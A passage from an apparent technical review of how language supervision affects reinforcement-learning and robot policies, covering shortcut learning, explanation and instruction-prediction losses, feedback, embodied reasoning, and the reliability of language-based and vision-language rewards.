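| Familiar layouts and instructions | 92% | 15% |
| Objects in swapped positions | 56% | 8% |
| New combinations of familiar words | 39% | 14% |
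| Both changes | 36% | 12% |

The policy clearly used the instruction, so the training set achieved its first aim. But π0.5 lost more than a third of its score when the objects swapped places, even though the sentences were the same as in training. In the tasks about spatial relations, such as picking the object to the left of another, six of the nine policies scored zero after the swap. Random choices would probably have produced an occasional success, so these policies seem more likely to have learned to go to a particular place when given a particular sentence, treating the sentence as an arbitrary identifier.

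Jiang and colleagues found similar evidence on LIBERO-Goal. When they replaced the object names in each instruction with random nouns, π0.5 still completed the original task 82% of the time, compared with only 12% when they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. Apparently the rest of the sentence was enough to identify the task, so the policy didn't need to link the nouns to objects.

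Making the words necessary therefore teaches a policy to tell sentences apart, which is less than understanding them. For the policy to connect "left" with a direction, or "red" with a colour, training also has to vary what each word refers to. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) attributes the shortcuts that policies learn to limited diversity within individual robot datasets and large differences between them. Guo and colleagues found that the gap remained with a stronger pretrained model, with extra training on questions and answers, and with two methods for strengthening the influence of language, including the one from *LangForce*.

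Additional examples of the neglected tasks seem to help. On a real robot, Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of one task per scene and zero, one or two demonstrations of the alternatives. Over four alternative tasks, with ten trials each, the robot succeeded 3 times out of 40 with no demonstrations, 8 with one and 22 with two. When they also amplified the influence of the words, these totals rose to 8, 20 and 30. With so few trials the exact numbers are unreliable, but the improvement from two demonstrations is large.

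The extra examples don't always require new demonstrations. *CAST* (2025) adds counterfactual labels, which are alternative instructions and matching actions for situations the robot has already recorded. A policy trained without these labels largely ignored language, and in scenes with several plausible tasks it often wavered between them. An otherwise identical policy trained with the labels succeeded about twice as often in such scenes. The labels are written in words, but they also pair the same scene with different correct actions, which the original data didn't do.

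## Does learning to predict explanations remove shortcuts?

Counterfactual labels weaken a shortcut by adding actions that the original data lacked. Explanations might weaken it without changing the recorded behaviour. For example, if the red ball is always in the corner, the trainer can leave it there and teach the agent to explain that it succeeded because the ball was red.

### The explanation loss

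Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this idea with reinforcement learning in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They define an explanation as a string that connects a situation and the agent's behaviour to the structure of the task. For example, "Turning on the oven heats it up, to prepare for baking" is an explanation, but "the oven is silver" is one only if the colour matters to the task.

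Their agent's network processes the image, stores information in a memory, and has several outputs that all read from that memory. One output chooses the action and another produces a sentence, word by word. If the correct explanation consists of the words w₁ … w_k and m is the current state of the memory, the explanation loss is

L_expl = −Σ log p(w_j | w₁ … w_{j−1}, m).

The loss is zero if the network gives every correct word a probability of 1. With the weights that Lampinen and colleagues list for their two-dimensional tasks, the total objective, which training tries to minimise, is

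L = L_policy + 0.5 L_value − 0.01 H + L_image + 0.033 L_expl.

The first two terms come from reinforcement learning. H is the entropy of the agent's choice of action and encourages exploration, and L_image penalises errors in reconstructing the image from memory. Lampinen and colleagues chose the weight 0.033 so that the explanation term would be about as large as the reinforcement learning terms early in training.

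Suppose an explanation ends in "striped", and the network gives that word a probability of 0.1 and every other word in the explanation a probability of 1. L_expl is then −ln 0.1, or 2.3, which adds 0.076 to the total. To reduce L_expl, training adjusts the sentence output and the memory and image processing it relies on. The memory and image processing must then keep track of texture. The policy reads from the same memory, so it can use texture too, although nothing in the objective requires it to.

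Agents that received the same explanations as input did no better than agents without explanations. Agents that both received and predicted them did worse than agents that only predicted them, presumably because they could copy the sentence without learning the structure of the task. A network can also ignore an input without raising its loss, which it can't do with a prediction target. Prediction is also more practical because nobody has to supply explanations at test time.

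### The odd one out

Most of the experiments used rooms with four objects, one of which was unique in a single respect, such as its colour. The other features came in pairs, so the agent had to compare all four objects to find the odd one out. It earned a reward of 1 for choosing that object. A program supplied two kinds of explanation during training. When the agent was next to an object, it had to predict a description such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After choosing an object, it had to predict a reason, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped".

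Agents that predicted explanations chose correctly 91.3% of the time in a two-dimensional room, compared with 61.9% for agents that did not. In a three-dimensional room, they chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 29.5%, and guessing would give 25%. The two-dimensional agents that did not predict explanations had mastered only the episodes that depended on position, and had partly learned those that depended on colour. When Lampinen and colleagues made position and colour the only features that ever mattered, agents without explanations learned as quickly as the others. Explanations therefore helped with features that the network would otherwise not have fully learned.

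Another experiment tested a shortcut directly. In every training episode, three objects matched one another and the correct object differed from them in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the full reward by using any one of these features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Some agents trained without explanations, and others with explanations that mentioned only one of the features.

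| Feature | Choices that followed it, no explanations | Choices that followed it, explanations naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

The rewards followed the same rule in all four conditions, and only the sentences differed. Each condition had only three training runs, but the effect is large and is strong evidence that words can determine which of several equally rewarded goals an agent pursues.

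This result is compatible with the earlier argument that confounded episodes can't teach a policy what "coin" means, because the particular colours, shapes and textures in this experiment varied from one episode to the next. A unique square could be red or blue, so the agent could not predict the word "square" from colour. Only the explanations, not the reward, distinguished the three features.

In CoinRun, by contrast, if every successful episode came with the explanation "correct because you reached the coin", the agent could learn to produce the sentence without looking at the coin, and the explanation loss would soon provide no further training signal. The object named in the explanation would have to vary, perhaps with a gem in some levels and a coin in others. Even then, the network might identify the object and keep running to the right. The confounded experiment doesn't show whether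 this would happen, because its agent could not use an object's type of position as a shortcut.

The study also doesn't show that the explanations have to be in natural language. The agents had no prior knowledge of English, and the program used a single word or hyphenated phrase for each feature value. Lampinen and colleagues accept that predicting something other than language could probably serve the same purpose, if it highlighted the same features. They didn't test replacing the sentences with a numerical code.

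### Learning to experiment

An agent that can intervene in its environment has another way to separate confounded features. In a harder version of the task, only one of colour, shape and texture mattered in each episode, and the agent could not observe which. It had three trials to find out, and in each it could use a magic wand to change one feature of one object, then pick an object and see whether it earned a reward. In the fourth trial the wand no longer worked, and one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and another a unique texture. A correct choice in that trial earned 10 points, compared with 1 in the earlier trials.

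The explanations in training named the hidden feature, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape, and other objects are squares", but at test time the agent had to discover the feature by experiment. Agents trained with explanations succeeded 96.9% of the time on easy levels, where the agent could pick the object it had just changed, and 90.5% of the time on hard levels, where changing one object made a different one unique. Agents trained without explanations scored about 24% on both, no better than guessing.

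Lampinen and colleagues also used these tasks to find out what makes an explanation useful. Sentences drawn at random from all possible rooms didn't help in any experiment, so producing structured text isn't enough. Sentences that fitted the room but appeared regardless of what the agent did helped somewhat in the basic task, though learning was much slower, and didn't help in the wand tasks. Reconstructing the image didn't replace explanations either, although it gave the network far more information than a short sentence.

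In one control, the agent spent half of its episodes following instructions. It received a word such as "red" and earned a reward for choosing the matching object. This required the agent to recognise the same features as the odd-one-out task, but didn't noticeably speed up learning of that task. Predicting the words as explanations was therefore more effective than using them as instructions, although this comparison rests on only two runs per condition.

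### Explanations for agents that imitate

The agents in these experiments could try actions and see the rewards. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tests whether explanations also help agents that only imitate recordings. It repeats the confounded experiment with an expert that always chose the object unique in all three respects. The imitators again followed whichever feature they had learned to explain.

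Explanations also helped imitators learn the wand tasks from an expert's experiments. They could then experiment successfully with new combinations of features and in rooms harder than any in the recordings. But in a simpler environment with five numerical variables, agents did not need explanations. They learned by imitation to intervene on each variable and use the results, even when one variable affected another in a way that never occurred in training, and they achieved close to the best possible reward.

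Explanations worked as input for a pretrained language model. Lampinen and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, four written examples of the wand task in which only two of the three features mattered. The model could handle the third feature only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. Unlike the earlier agents, Chinchilla had already been trained on language, so it could use an explanation without first learning what the words meant.

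### Predicting the next step of a plan

Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto (2023), in *Improving Long-Horizon Imitation through Instruction Prediction*, applied a similar loss to agents that receive goals in words. They distinguish a goal, such as putting the purple box next to the grey ball, from the instructions for reaching it, such as "open the purple door". The agent receives the goal and learns to predict the current instruction alongside its next action. The objective is

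L = L_action + λ L_instruction,

where λ sets the weight of the second term, and both terms depend on the same internal representation. The agent doesn't need the instructions at test. On BossLevel, the hardest level of BabyAI, success rates on unseen missions were as follows.

| Demonstrations | Without instruction prediction | With instruction prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 37.3% | 39.4% |
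| 25,000 | 39.9% | 55.4% |
| 50,000 | 40.2% | 70.3% |
| 100,000 | 48.4% | 78.6% |

Adding instructions to half the demonstrations helped more than doubling the number of demonstrations. Agents trained on 25,000 demonstrations, half of them with instructions, succeeded 50.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for agents trained on 50,000 demonstrations without instructions. Training agents to predict future actions instead of instructions did not help, so the benefit doesn't come simply from making the network look ahead.

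Hejna and colleagues also report where the method helped little or not at all. With 12,500 demonstrations the gain was small, probably because the agents overfitted. On ALFRED, a collection of simulated household tasks, agents scored 28.3% without the method and 28.5% with it. In a crafting game the method helped with three-step tasks but not with five-step ones, and the training data contained only one five-step task.

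To explain the ALFRED result, they trained models to predict the instructions from the goal alone. These models predicted 96.9% of the words or word pieces correctly, compared with 99.0% for models that were also given the scene. In BabyAI, the figures were 86.4% and 92.4%. If an agent can predict the next instruction from the goal, it has little need to extract anything from the scene.

The BabyAI test missions were new, but any shortcut that worked in training still worked in them. The results therefore show that predicting steps helps agents plan with limited data, but they don't show that it corrects a wrong goal.

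### Feedback as input and as target

Feedback resembles an explanation because it tells the agent what its last action achieved or why it failed. *Is Feedback All You Need?* (McCallum, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2023) gave BabyAI agents such feedback as input but did not train them to predict it. A program wrote sentences such as "You can't move forward while you're facing the wall" and reported each completed part of the task. The agents learned from recordings of random behaviour.

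At test, a fixed placeholder usually replaced the feedback. In new kinds of situation, agents trained with the instruction and both types of feedback achieved 2.4 percentage points more of the required subgoals than agents trained with only the instruction. Adding only task feedback lowered the score by 2.2 points on average, and by 24 points on the level GoToLocal. Agents trained with both types generally did worse when given real feedback at test. McCallum and colleagues suspect that this feedback differed too much from the feedback on random behaviour in training.

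*FOSSIL* (McCallum, Parekh and Suglia, 2025) added prediction. It trained agents on a mixture of good and flawed demonstrations, again with feedback as input, and some agents also had to predict a numerical encoding of the next feedback sentence. Across several kinds of generalisation, agents trained on the same demonstrations without feedback succeeded 39.1% of the time on average. The average success rate was 62.8% with language feedback and 64.1% with both language feedback and prediction.

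Most of the improvement therefore came from receiving feedback. Rewards given about as often as the sentences worked at least as well, averaging 65.8%, so the wording was not essential. Predicting language feedback helped most with new sequences of instructions, where success rose from 59.1% to 66.1%, but it slightly reduced success in rooms with new layouts or more obstacles.

The comparison with the 39.1% also favours feedback, because the agents trained with feedback normally received it at test too, from a program that knew the goal. When McCallum and colleagues withheld it, the performance of agents trained on language feedback collapsed, and learning to predict the feedback did not prevent this. Only agents trained with language, rewards and prediction together kept 70–80% of their original performance. These results fit the earlier finding that explanations help less when the agent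 also receives them as input.

### Written reasoning in robot training

Some vision-language-action models write a plan, the current subtask and the positions of objects before each movement. Training them to do this improves generalisation, but generating the text first makes the robot slow. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benefit remains if the robot doesn't generate the text at test time.

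They trained otherwise similar policies in several ways. Co-training, the closest equivalent of the explanation loss, used half of each training batch to teach reasoning and the other half to teach actions. Pre-training taught reasoning first and actions afterwards. Reasoning dropout taught the model to write the reasoning and then the action, but left the reasoning out of some training examples so that the model could also act without it. Scaffolding supplied the reasoning as input during training but did not train the model to predict it. The last version added empty "thinking" tokens, which gave the model more computation but no extra information.

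On the simulated LIBERO-90 tasks, a policy trained with reasoning dropout succeeded about 90% of the time without producing any text at test time, roughly matching a policy that wrote out its full reasoning. Pre-training improved on the standard policy by 5.4%, while co-training and scaffolding gave smaller improvements. Empty tokens gave no improvement, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit.

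Less of the benefit remained on a real robot, in tests that included unseen objects and new spatial relations. Full reasoning worked best. Pre-training and dropout still outperformed standard policies by 10% to 19% and ran about three times as fast as full reasoning, but here pre-training did better than dropout. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) has since used the same dropout comparison to separate useful supervision from dependence on the text for different kinds of reasoning.

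Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to write the reasoning improves the model's internal representations, while attending to the reasoning when predicting actions helps the model use those representations. This would explain why dropout did better than co-training in simulation. The distinction also matters for the robots that ignored a changed instruction, because their networks contained the name of the new target but the policy didn't act on it. A loss that only trains a network to name the right object might not fix that problem.

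### Who writes the explanation

In the odd-one-out tasks, the program that wrote the explanations also assigned the rewards, so it had access to the exact reason a choice was correct. The BabyAI experiments had a similar advantage. Hejna and colleagues took their instructions from the planner that produced the demonstrations, and both feedback studies generated feedback using rules with access to the state of the game. In the 2025 study, McCallum and colleagues chose such rules partly to avoid the inconsistencies of model-written feedback.

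Real robots have no such program, so researchers typically use large pretrained models to annotate the recordings with reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues suggested in 2022 that such models could describe the properties of objects, but warned that they might lack information about the causal structure of a particular task. They considered human annotation an alternative, since people find it natural to explain things. People had written the instructions for the crafting game.

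A model that annotates confounded recordings faces the same ambiguity as the agent. It might label a successful CoinRun episode "correct because the character reached the end of the level", which would fit every training level. It could do better only by using background knowledge, as GPT-3 did when it selected variables by their descriptions. A person who hadn't noticed the shortcut could make the same mistake.

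The measured harm from wrong explanations depends on the type of error. In the odd-one-out tasks, agents trained on random explanations did about as well as agents trained on none. This is expected because a network can't predict a random sentence from the scene, so it can learn only how often each word occurs. Random sentences did far more harm as input at test. When the 2025 agents trained on language feedback received random English sentences at random moments, their performance collapsed.

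A consistent mistake in training is probably more dangerous than a random one, because the network can learn it. Lampinen and colleagues did not test explanations that were plausible but false, but their confounded experiment suggests the likely effect. Suppose the designer had wanted the agent to choose by shape, but the annotator had explained every choice by texture. The agent would have chosen by texture about 86% of the time. Each explanation would still have described the object correctly, so checking them against the images would not have revealed the mistake.

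We don't know how many such mistakes an agent can tolerate, but missing labels seem to matter less than wrong ones. Agents trained on 50,000 BabyAI demonstrations succeeded 68.6% of the time when half the demonstrations had instructions and 70.3% when all of them did. An annotator who is unsure why an action was correct may therefore do better to leave out the explanation than to guess.

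## Do rewards computed from language guide or mislead?

An explanation loss leaves the reward unchanged, but other methods use a separate model to compute the reward from the instruction. In many of these systems, the policy never receives the instruction, so it can learn about it only through the reward.

### From a sentence to a number

Language reward shaping gives an agent extra reward when its behaviour appears to match a text instruction. It is meant for tasks where the environment itself rarely gives reward. The usual example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb down ladders and get past a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that a standard agent still scored 0 after more than 200 million frames.

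Extra reward can also distract an agent. If standing near a ladder earns a little at every step because it resembles "climb the ladder", the agent may never leave. Potential-based shaping prevents this. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), an estimate of how promising it is, and a step from s to s′ earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose the discount factor γ is 1 and approaching the ladder raises the potential Φ from 0.2 to 0.5. The agent gains 0.3 by approaching and loses 0.3 by leaving, so walking back and forth earns no extra reward. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because the intermediate terms cancel. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, point out that the potential of every final state must be zero. The total is then −Φ(s₀) whatever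 the agent does, so the best policies under the original reward remain best.

This guarantee also limits how far shaping can correct a wrong goal. On the CoinRun training levels, fetching the coin and running to the right-hand end earned the same reward. Potential-based shaping for "get the coin" would leave the two behaviours tied, though it might affect which one the agent learned first.

*Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Niekum and Mooney, 2019) builds a potential from free-form instructions. Its model, LEARN, takes the instruction and how often the agent has used each of the game's 18 actions so far. It outputs the probability p_R that the instruction and the actions are related and the probability p_U that they are not, and the potential is p_R − p_U. If p_R rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the potential rises from 0.2 to 0.4. With a discount factor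 γ of 0.99, the agent earns 0.99 × 0.4 − 0.2, or about 0.20, for that step. This amount is multiplied by a weight and added to the game's reward.

Goyal and colleagues trained LEARN on 6,870 descriptions that online workers wrote for three-second clips of people playing, with mismatched clips and descriptions as negative examples. They tested it on 15 tasks that each required the agent to move from one place in the game to another. In 500,000 steps, agents with the language reward succeeded 1,529 times on average, compared with 903 for agents without it. (The paper reports a 60% improvement, but these figures give 69%.) The language reward significantly sped up learning in 11 tasks and slowed it in one.

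Counting actions discards a lot of the sentence. "Jump over the skull while going to the left" becomes a preference for jumping and moving left, in any order and with or without a skull. LEARN was also unreliable on the word "jump", probably because the game has separate actions for jumping left, right and on the spot, and people use the same word for all three. The task on which language slowed learning was described in phrases such as "Jump once then down". *Temporal Video-Language Alignment Network for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Ramachandra and Yu, 2023) extends LEARN and reports more completed tasks on average than with the original.

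### Rewards in new settings

Shaping adds to a reward that already defines success. A more ambitious approach replaces that reward with a learned one. The argument is that knowing what an instruction requires should transfer to new situations better than knowing how to carry it out. For example, "Go to the fruit bowl" describes the same outcome in every house, even though the route differs.

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, using a system called AGILE in a small grid of coloured blocks. AGILE's reward model learns from instructions paired with scenes that satisfy them. Its negative examples are states the agent has reached while trying to follow an instruction. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the model assigns a probability above 0.5 that a state satisfies the instruction.

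As the agent improves, more of the states labelled as failures are really successes, and training on them would teach the reward model to reject correct scenes. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore rank the agent's states by the reward model's score and use only the lowest-scoring 25% as negatives. With this correction, agents succeeded 99.5% of the time on instructions such as putting a red circle directly above a blue square. Agents trained without a tenth of the 990 template instructions did as well on those as on the rest.

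Bahdanau and colleagues then changed the grid so that red squares could not move. Success on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Training the policy further in the changed grid, with the old reward model, raised success to 69.3%. The reward model was therefore still useful after the change had made the policy less effective, although they don't report how far the true reward would have raised the score.

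A reward model of this type can learn a shortcut too. If every finished scene for "go to the red ball" had the ball in the corner, the model could learn to reward the agent for being in the corner. In a second task, agents arranged blocks into shapes, and the example scenes showed each shape in many positions, orientations and colours. This variety helped the model learn what the shape words referred to, much as varied training helps a policy.

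In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) compared rewards with policies more directly. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would make the demonstrated behaviour a good choice. Their agents moved through simulated houses and received template instructions such as "go to the cup" or "move the cup to the bed". Some test tasks combined familiar objects and places in new ways, and others took place in houses that were not in the training set.

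| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that imitates the best actions | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Learned reward, exact planning | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Model fitted to the true reward, exact planning | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |
| Learned reward, trial and error | 8.0% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Learned reward, trial and error with ideal shaping | 12.9% | 14.1% | 14.9% |
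| Model fitted to the true reward, trial and error with ideal shaping | 54.7% | 58.9% | 57.5% |

The first two rows support the argument, since the learned reward kept over half of its success rate in new houses and the policy kept about a fifth. But the reward had an advantage in this comparison, because exact planning used a complete map of the new house to compute the best behaviour, while the policy had neither a map nor any practice there. When the agent had to learn by trial and error instead, the learned reward did no better than the policy.

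Exploration was part of the difficulty, because an agent moving at random hardly ever completes one of these tasks. To separate this from errors in the reward, Fu and colleagues added shaping with an ideal potential, computed from the map. The model fitted to the true reward then reached 57.5% in new houses, but the learned reward reached only 14.9%. Fu and colleagues suggest that the learned reward contains small spurious peaks. A planner can ignore them because it takes into account the large reward at the goal, but an agent that hasn't yet found the goal may settle on one.

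They also found a more systematic error. In tasks that involved moving an object, the learned reward functions often rewarded the agent for reaching the destination even if it hadn't put the object down.

### When half a match earns half the reward

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, argue that errors like this last one are a general weakness of language rewards. An instruction sets several conditions, which can include actions, states and their order. Even "cut down the tree" specifies both an action and an object. Networks trained by gradual adjustment tend to give an intermediate score to a partial match, where behaviour meets only some of the conditions, and a single number can't show which condition the agent failed to meet. The encoders behind these models are also fairly insensitive to order.

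Their convergence argument concerns how a partial match slows learning. Let P_G be the probability that the agent's current behaviour reaches the goal and P_L the probability that it only partly matches the instruction, and let G_G and G_L be the average total rewards for each. If all other behaviour earns nothing, the expected reward is

P_G G_G + P_L G_L = (P_G + P_L) G_L + P_G (G_G − G_L).

Only the last term favours the right behaviour over the partial match, and it shrinks as G_L approaches G_G. The first term grows with G_L and pulls the policy towards any partial match.

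Suppose that early in training, an agent follows the instruction correctly in 2% of episodes, receiving a reward of 1 each time, and partly matches the instruction in 40%.

| Reward for a partial match | Gap between right and partly right | First term | Last term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

A reward of 0.5 for a partial match halves both the gap and the term that favours the right behaviour. The agent's average reward rises from 0.02 to 0.22, but 0.20 of that comes from episodes where it does the wrong thing. The agent should eventually learn the right behaviour, which still earns more per episode, but most of its early evidence favours the partial match.

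The derivation simplifies by dividing all policies into three groups and assuming that a partial match never reaches the goal. It also requires the agent to keep its partial reward at the end of the episode. Under potential-based shaping with a final potential of zero, the total extra reward would be the same for success and failure, so it wouldn't narrow the gap. Huang and colleagues describe their scheme as approximately potential-based, but their argument assumes that partial matches end with a positive total.

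### Three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge

Huang and colleagues took instructions from game forums, such as "climb down the ladder and jump over the skull when it comes close", and used them in three rooms of the game. Their baseline agent combined PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with RND, which gives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They then added one of four language rewards to this baseline.

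The first reward came from a trained model that judged whether the agent's recent behaviour matched the current sentence. A program simulated the other three by comparing the agent's path with prepared target paths. The exact version rewarded only full matches in the right order. The partial version also gave 0.5 for a partial match in the right order, and the out-of-order version did the same but ignored order. The numbers below measure how early and how often the agents succeeded during training, with ten runs per room.

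| Language reward added to the baseline | Room A1 | Room A2 | Room B3 | Average | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 0.633 | 0.817 | 0.550 | 100% |
| Learned | 0.174 | 0 | 0.033 | 0.069 | 16.7% |
| Simulated, exact | 0.433 | 0.571 | 0.821 | 0.608 | 100% |
| Simulated, partial | 0.225 | 0.165 | 0.161 | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| Simulated, out of order | 0.152 | 0 | 0 | 0.051 | 16.7% |

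The learned reward severely hurt the performance of an agent that had succeeded in every run. Poor data or a badly chosen network can't explain the whole effect, because the partial version had neither problem and still cut the average score by two thirds. The out-of-order version did as badly as the learned reward. In room A2, agents kept pursuing the reward for the last sentence, which told them to leave through the left door, even though they needed a key to open it.

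The averages hide large differences between rooms. In A1, the easiest room, none of the language rewards caused a significant loss, and the exact reward doubled the score. In A2, the exact reward made learning slightly but significantly slower. The baseline agent had found a quicker way down by jumping off a ledge, while the instructions sent the other agents down the ladder. An accurate language reward can therefore slow an agent down if the person who wrote the instruction didn't know the best solution.

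Missing details did less damage than partial rewards. When Huang and colleagues left out intermediate steps, learning did not slow significantly, since the agents could work out how to get from one mentioned step to the next. Leaving out a whole type of information, such as every action, made learning slower and less predictable.

They attribute earlier successes with language rewards partly to weak comparisons. PPO without the exploration bonus never solved any of the three rooms. With the exact simulated reward, it solved A2 in every run and scored 0.287. Language therefore helped the weaker agent, but that agent still scored less than half as much as the agent with the bonus and no language. The 2019 tests of LEARN had also compared language with PPO alone.

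These experiments measure learning speed in three rooms of one game. Each agent's success was measured in the room where it trained, and the policy had no new instruction to follow, so the results don't show whether language helps with new goals. The experiments also include only one learned reward model, and even in its best reported configuration, a third of the behaviour it accepted did not match the instruction. The reported percentages are round numbers, which suggests a very small test set.

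Like the CoinRun agents, the agents at the locked door competently pursued the wrong thing. They did so because the reward itself was wrong and they learned what they were rewarded for, whereas the CoinRun agents generalised wrongly from a correct reward.

### False positives in vision-language rewards

Recent systems usually compute the reward with a pretrained vision-language model. Some use cosine similarity, as Adaptive Return-conditioned Policy did in CoinRun, and others ask the model whether the agent has succeeded.

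Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, tested cosine rewards in Montezuma's Revenge, in the two-dimensional survival game Crafter, and in a hard Minigrid level that requires a sequence of tasks. They took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction and broke the match by putting "do not" in front of the instruction, playing the behaviour backwards, swapping the order of two steps or cutting one of them off. The similarity scores stayed high. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents even received rewards for falling off cliffs.

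The table shows scores for one of the two reward models, which judges single images. Scores can be compared only within a column. BiMI is a remedy described below.

| Added reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPO alone) | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Language reward | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Language reward with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
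| Language reward with BiMI, plus exploration bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Both the plain language reward and the second reward model did worse than no added reward in all three games. This qualifies the earlier finding that language helps a weak baseline, because that finding relied on an exact simulated reward. LEARN had beaten PPO while using an imperfect reward, but on short tasks within the game. According to the 2024 study, such success did not extend to the full game.

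The same study compared false positives (rewards for behaviour that doesn't match the instruction) with false negatives (missing rewards for behaviour that does). To simulate false negatives, one reward function omitted x% of the correct rewards. To simulate false positives, another added a reward of 0.1 at locations covering x% of the map. The false positives did more harm. However, x% of the map may include far more places than x% of the correct rewards, so the agent may have faced many more false positives than false negatives.

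False positives aren't always harmful. Early in training, AGILE's reward model had a false positive rate of 20% to 50%, yet its agents learned faster than agents trained with the same algorithm on the true reward. Bahdanau and colleagues suspect that the mistaken rewards helped because they gave beginners something achievable to learn from. These errors were temporary, because the agent's failed attempts became negative examples for the reward model, which grew stricter. The 2024 study did not update its vision-language models while the agents trained, so an agent could keep exploiting the same mistake.

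The problem persists with much stronger models. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's judgement of success as the reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model had often classified the attempt as a success as soon as the robot picked up the nut, so it again rewarded a partial match.

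*RoboReward* (2026) gives similar examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it in the air above, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. According to *MARVL* (2026), such rewards can fluctuate widely even during a perfect demonstration, because the models are insensitive to small physical differences.

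### Stricter judgements, comparisons and better prompts

Most remedies make the reward harder to earn. BiMI, the method from the 2024 study, gives a single reward when the similarity exceeds a high threshold q, and reduces the reward for instructions that the model seems to detect everywhere:

r = max(1[p(l | τ) ≥ q] − p(l), 0).

p(l | τ) is the similarity between the instruction l and the behaviour τ, and the bracket equals 1 if this similarity reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. p(l) is the share of steps in the previous round of training at which the similarity for that instruction reached the threshold. If the model detected "climb the ladder" in 30% of those steps, the reward for a new detection is only 0.7.

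As the table shows, BiMI tripled the Minigrid score but lowered the Crafter score. It did best in Montezuma's Revenge when combined with the exploration bonus, clearly beating the bonus alone. The same combination was barely better than the bonus alone in Minigrid and much worse in Crafter. *MARVL*, which proposes a competing method, says that BiMI has not solved the false positive problem.

A simpler threshold can also help. *VLAW* (2026) accepts a robot's attempt as successful only if the vision-language model gives "yes" a probability above 0.8, instead of taking its yes-or-no answer. This substantially reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled attempts.

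Another approach is to ask the model which of two images is closer to the goal, which may be easier than scoring each one. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that similarity rewards depend heavily on how the task is worded, and trains the policy directly on these preferences. *GoalLadder* (2025) uses an Elo-style rating, like those for chess players, to reduce the effect of individual mistakes. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) finds that absolute scores tend to work well when the task has a clear measure of progress, while comparisons are more reliable for long or visually ambiguous tasks.

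Gumbsch and colleagues rewrite the instruction instead. Their method, Demo2Reward, starts with a few demonstrations in which a person has marked when the task is complete. A second model proposes new wordings, and the method keeps a wording p if it improves

O(p) = TNR(p) + 0.01 × TPR(p),

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the reward model correctly rejects and TPR the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. The small weight makes the method very cautious. A wording that accepts every success but also 2% of the unfinished clips scores 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, which is less than the 1.00 for a wording that rejects everything. To avoid ending up with such a useless wording, Gumbsch and colleagues run the search several times and keep the best result. They report that the rewritten instructions led to better policies than other vision-language rewards did, across a range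 of simulated robot tasks, and that the method also worked on a real robot.

The original sentence evidently did not specify success precisely enough for the reward model, though a person would have understood it. The demonstrations supplied the missing precision. But the unfinished clips all come from the early parts of successful demonstrations. An agent learning by trial and error will reach many states that no demonstrator passes through, and the reward model could still count some of them as successes, even with a wording that works well on the clips.

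Müller and Kudenko try to reduce the harm errors do rather than their number. A small vision-language model compares pairs of images, and a network learns a preference score from its answers. They map the score to between 0 and 0.9, use it as a potential, and set the potential of final states to zero. Because the potential never exceeds 0.9, reaching the goal, which earns 1, still gives a net reward after the agent loses the previous state's potential. In theory, a wrong comparison can then slow learning but can't change which policies are best. They report faster learning in two simulated robot environments, even though the smaller model's labels were less accurate.

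This protection requires the environment to supply a correct reward for completing the task. The environment then defines the goal, and language helps the agent reach it. Gumbsch and colleagues designed their method for robots that have no such reward, so the vision-language model's output has to define success, and the shaping guarantee doesn't cover errors in that output.

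## Does relabelling past behaviour in words reach new goals?

Hindsight relabelling changes an episode's instruction to match what the agent did. If an agent told to "go to the red ball" ends up at a blue key, the trainer stores the episode as a failure, then stores a copy with the same images and actions but with the instruction "go to the blue key" and a reward of 1.

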